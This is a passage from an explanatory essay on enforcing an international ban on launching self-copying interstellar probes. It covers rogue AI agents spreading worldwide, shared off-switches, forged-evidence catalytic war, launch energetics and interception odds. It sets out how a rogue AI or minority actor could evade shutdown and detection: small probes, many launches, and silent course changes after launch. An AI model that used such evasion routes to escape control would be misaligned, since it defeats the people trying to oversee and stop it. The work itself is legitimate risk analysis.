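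According to Vermeer, existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries much more important. When defenders know which machines to stop, local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre are probably better. A minority actor's project is easier to stop this way as long as it stays on its own servers.

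### Enforcement by several states

Countries that want to act together first have to agree on whom to act against. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to identify who was behind the attack before shaping an international response.

A mistake at this point could be disastrous. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) applies an old problem of nuclear strategy to AI. In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately draws two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. A minority actor that forged evidence of a foreign attack might likewise get its pursuers to fight each other instead of it.

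One remedy is to agree in advance on a violation that is easy to see. MIRI would forbid earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, because inspectors can monitor factories and buildings more easily than they can judge an AI's abilities. The penalties could be severe. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Forbidding these earlier steps means that everyone gives up or delays some of the benefits of advanced AI.

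Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that several states jointly control off-switches for dangerous projects. How well this works depends on how many of the states have to agree before a switch is used. Suppose five states share a switch, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to use it when it should and a 2% chance per year of wanting to use it when it shouldn't.

| Votes needed | Chance that they act when they should | Chance of a needless shutdown per year |
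|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | Almost none |
| Any two | More than 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 10% |

Requiring two votes looks far better than requiring unanimity or letting each state act alone, but the calculation assumes that the states judge independently. Allies who share intelligence will often make the same mistake, and a state may protect a friend. Russia, for example, used its UN Security Council veto to block action over Syria's chemical weapons. An off-switch also won't stop a hidden project, because the project's machines won't have one.

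*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules will be punished by more than they gained. If the punishment were certain, even a successful project would leave the offender worse off. Manheim argues the agreement would need no additional mechanisms. The agreement would also set out how any future superintelligence should remedy the rule-breaking that created it, though this helps only if the AI acts on it.

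States can also reduce the fears that drive a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with a large lead in AI could reassure its rivals. Such a country might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, limit what its hardware can be used for, and set up internal checks on the use of AI in war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Reassurance could help a great deal between governments that are mostly afraid of each other, but it gives a group that wants to launch a probe no reason to stop.

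### The energy and industry for a launch

Punishment and repair are of little use after a self-copying probe has left. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send such probes to every reachable galaxy, using technology that known physics allows.

They would first take Mercury apart. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, use the power to mine material and launch it into space, and make it into more solar collectors. These would beam energy back to speed up the mining. If it took five years to turn mined material into a working collector, the whole planet would be gone in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

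The collectors would then power launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg considered several kinds of rocket for this. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself and whatever else it needed.

| Rocket | Launch mass | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
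|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Taking apart a planet would be hard to hide for long. But most of Mercury would still be there after 27 years, and a defender that waited for unmistakable evidence would face an opponent with far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

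A minority actor can break the ban with much less, because it needs only one probe and one star. A fission-powered probe carrying Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machine at 10% of the speed of light would weigh less than 400 grams at launch, according to their rocket equation. It would reach the nearest star in about 42 years. If the launcher wasted half its energy, the launch would use about 94 gigawatt-hours, or four days' output from a large nuclear reactor.

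A heavier machine would take far more energy to launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper estimate for a self-copying machine is 500 tonnes, based on a cautious design from 1980. Launching one that heavy at the same speed would use more than nine years of the world's present energy consumption. Preparations for a single launch would therefore be much easier for a defender to detect if the machine has to be heavy, but nobody knows how small a self-copying machine can be.

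Even for the small probe, the launcher might reveal the project. A magnetic gun that accelerated the probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 4.6 million kilometres long, about 12 times the distance to the Moon. A laser could push the probe without a barrel, but the laser would have to be enormous.

### Could anyone catch a probe?

After the launch, a defender would need something faster. If the probe travels at speed *v*, the pursuer at speed *u*, and the star is a distance *d* away, the pursuer arrives first only if it leaves within

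*d*(1/*v* − 1/*u*)

of the probe's launch. With distance in light years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the answer is in years.

| Probe's speed | Pursuer's speed | Latest start, nearest star (4.2 light years) | Latest start, star 100 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34 years | 800 years |
| 50% | 80% | 3.2 years | 75 years |
| 80% | 99% | 1 year | 24 years |
| 99% | 100% (a beam of light) | 16 days | 1 year |

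Even a slow probe may not leave enough time to respond, because a majority that has kept to the ban has no launcher of its own. If it needed 31 years to build one, it would barely meet the 34-year deadline and would miss all the others for the nearest star. It could prepare by building interceptors that can't copy themselves and wouldn't settle anywhere, but these would probably have to be ready before the first illegal launch.

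The interceptor would also have to find its target. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing little more than a billionth of a gram would destroy it, but the pursuer would need to know the probe's path almost exactly. A probe that had switched off its equipment and changed course slightly after launch might be impossible to find.

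A determined actor would send more than one probe. If it launched 100 and the defender had a 95% chance of stopping each, the defender would have only a 0.6% chance of stopping them all. A defender without interceptors in place therefore has to detect the project before launch.

Attacks on Earth usually leave more room for error, because people can prepare to absorb and repair the damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand AI-related shocks without trying to slow AI progress. RAND argues elsewhere that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later.

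Suppose a defender faces 20 attempts a year and stops 95% of them, so that about one a year succeeds. If the attempts are cyberattacks that each cause $10 billion in damage when they succeed, the world can afford the repairs. If they are launches, a single success ends the ban, so the ban has only a 36% chance of surviving the first year.
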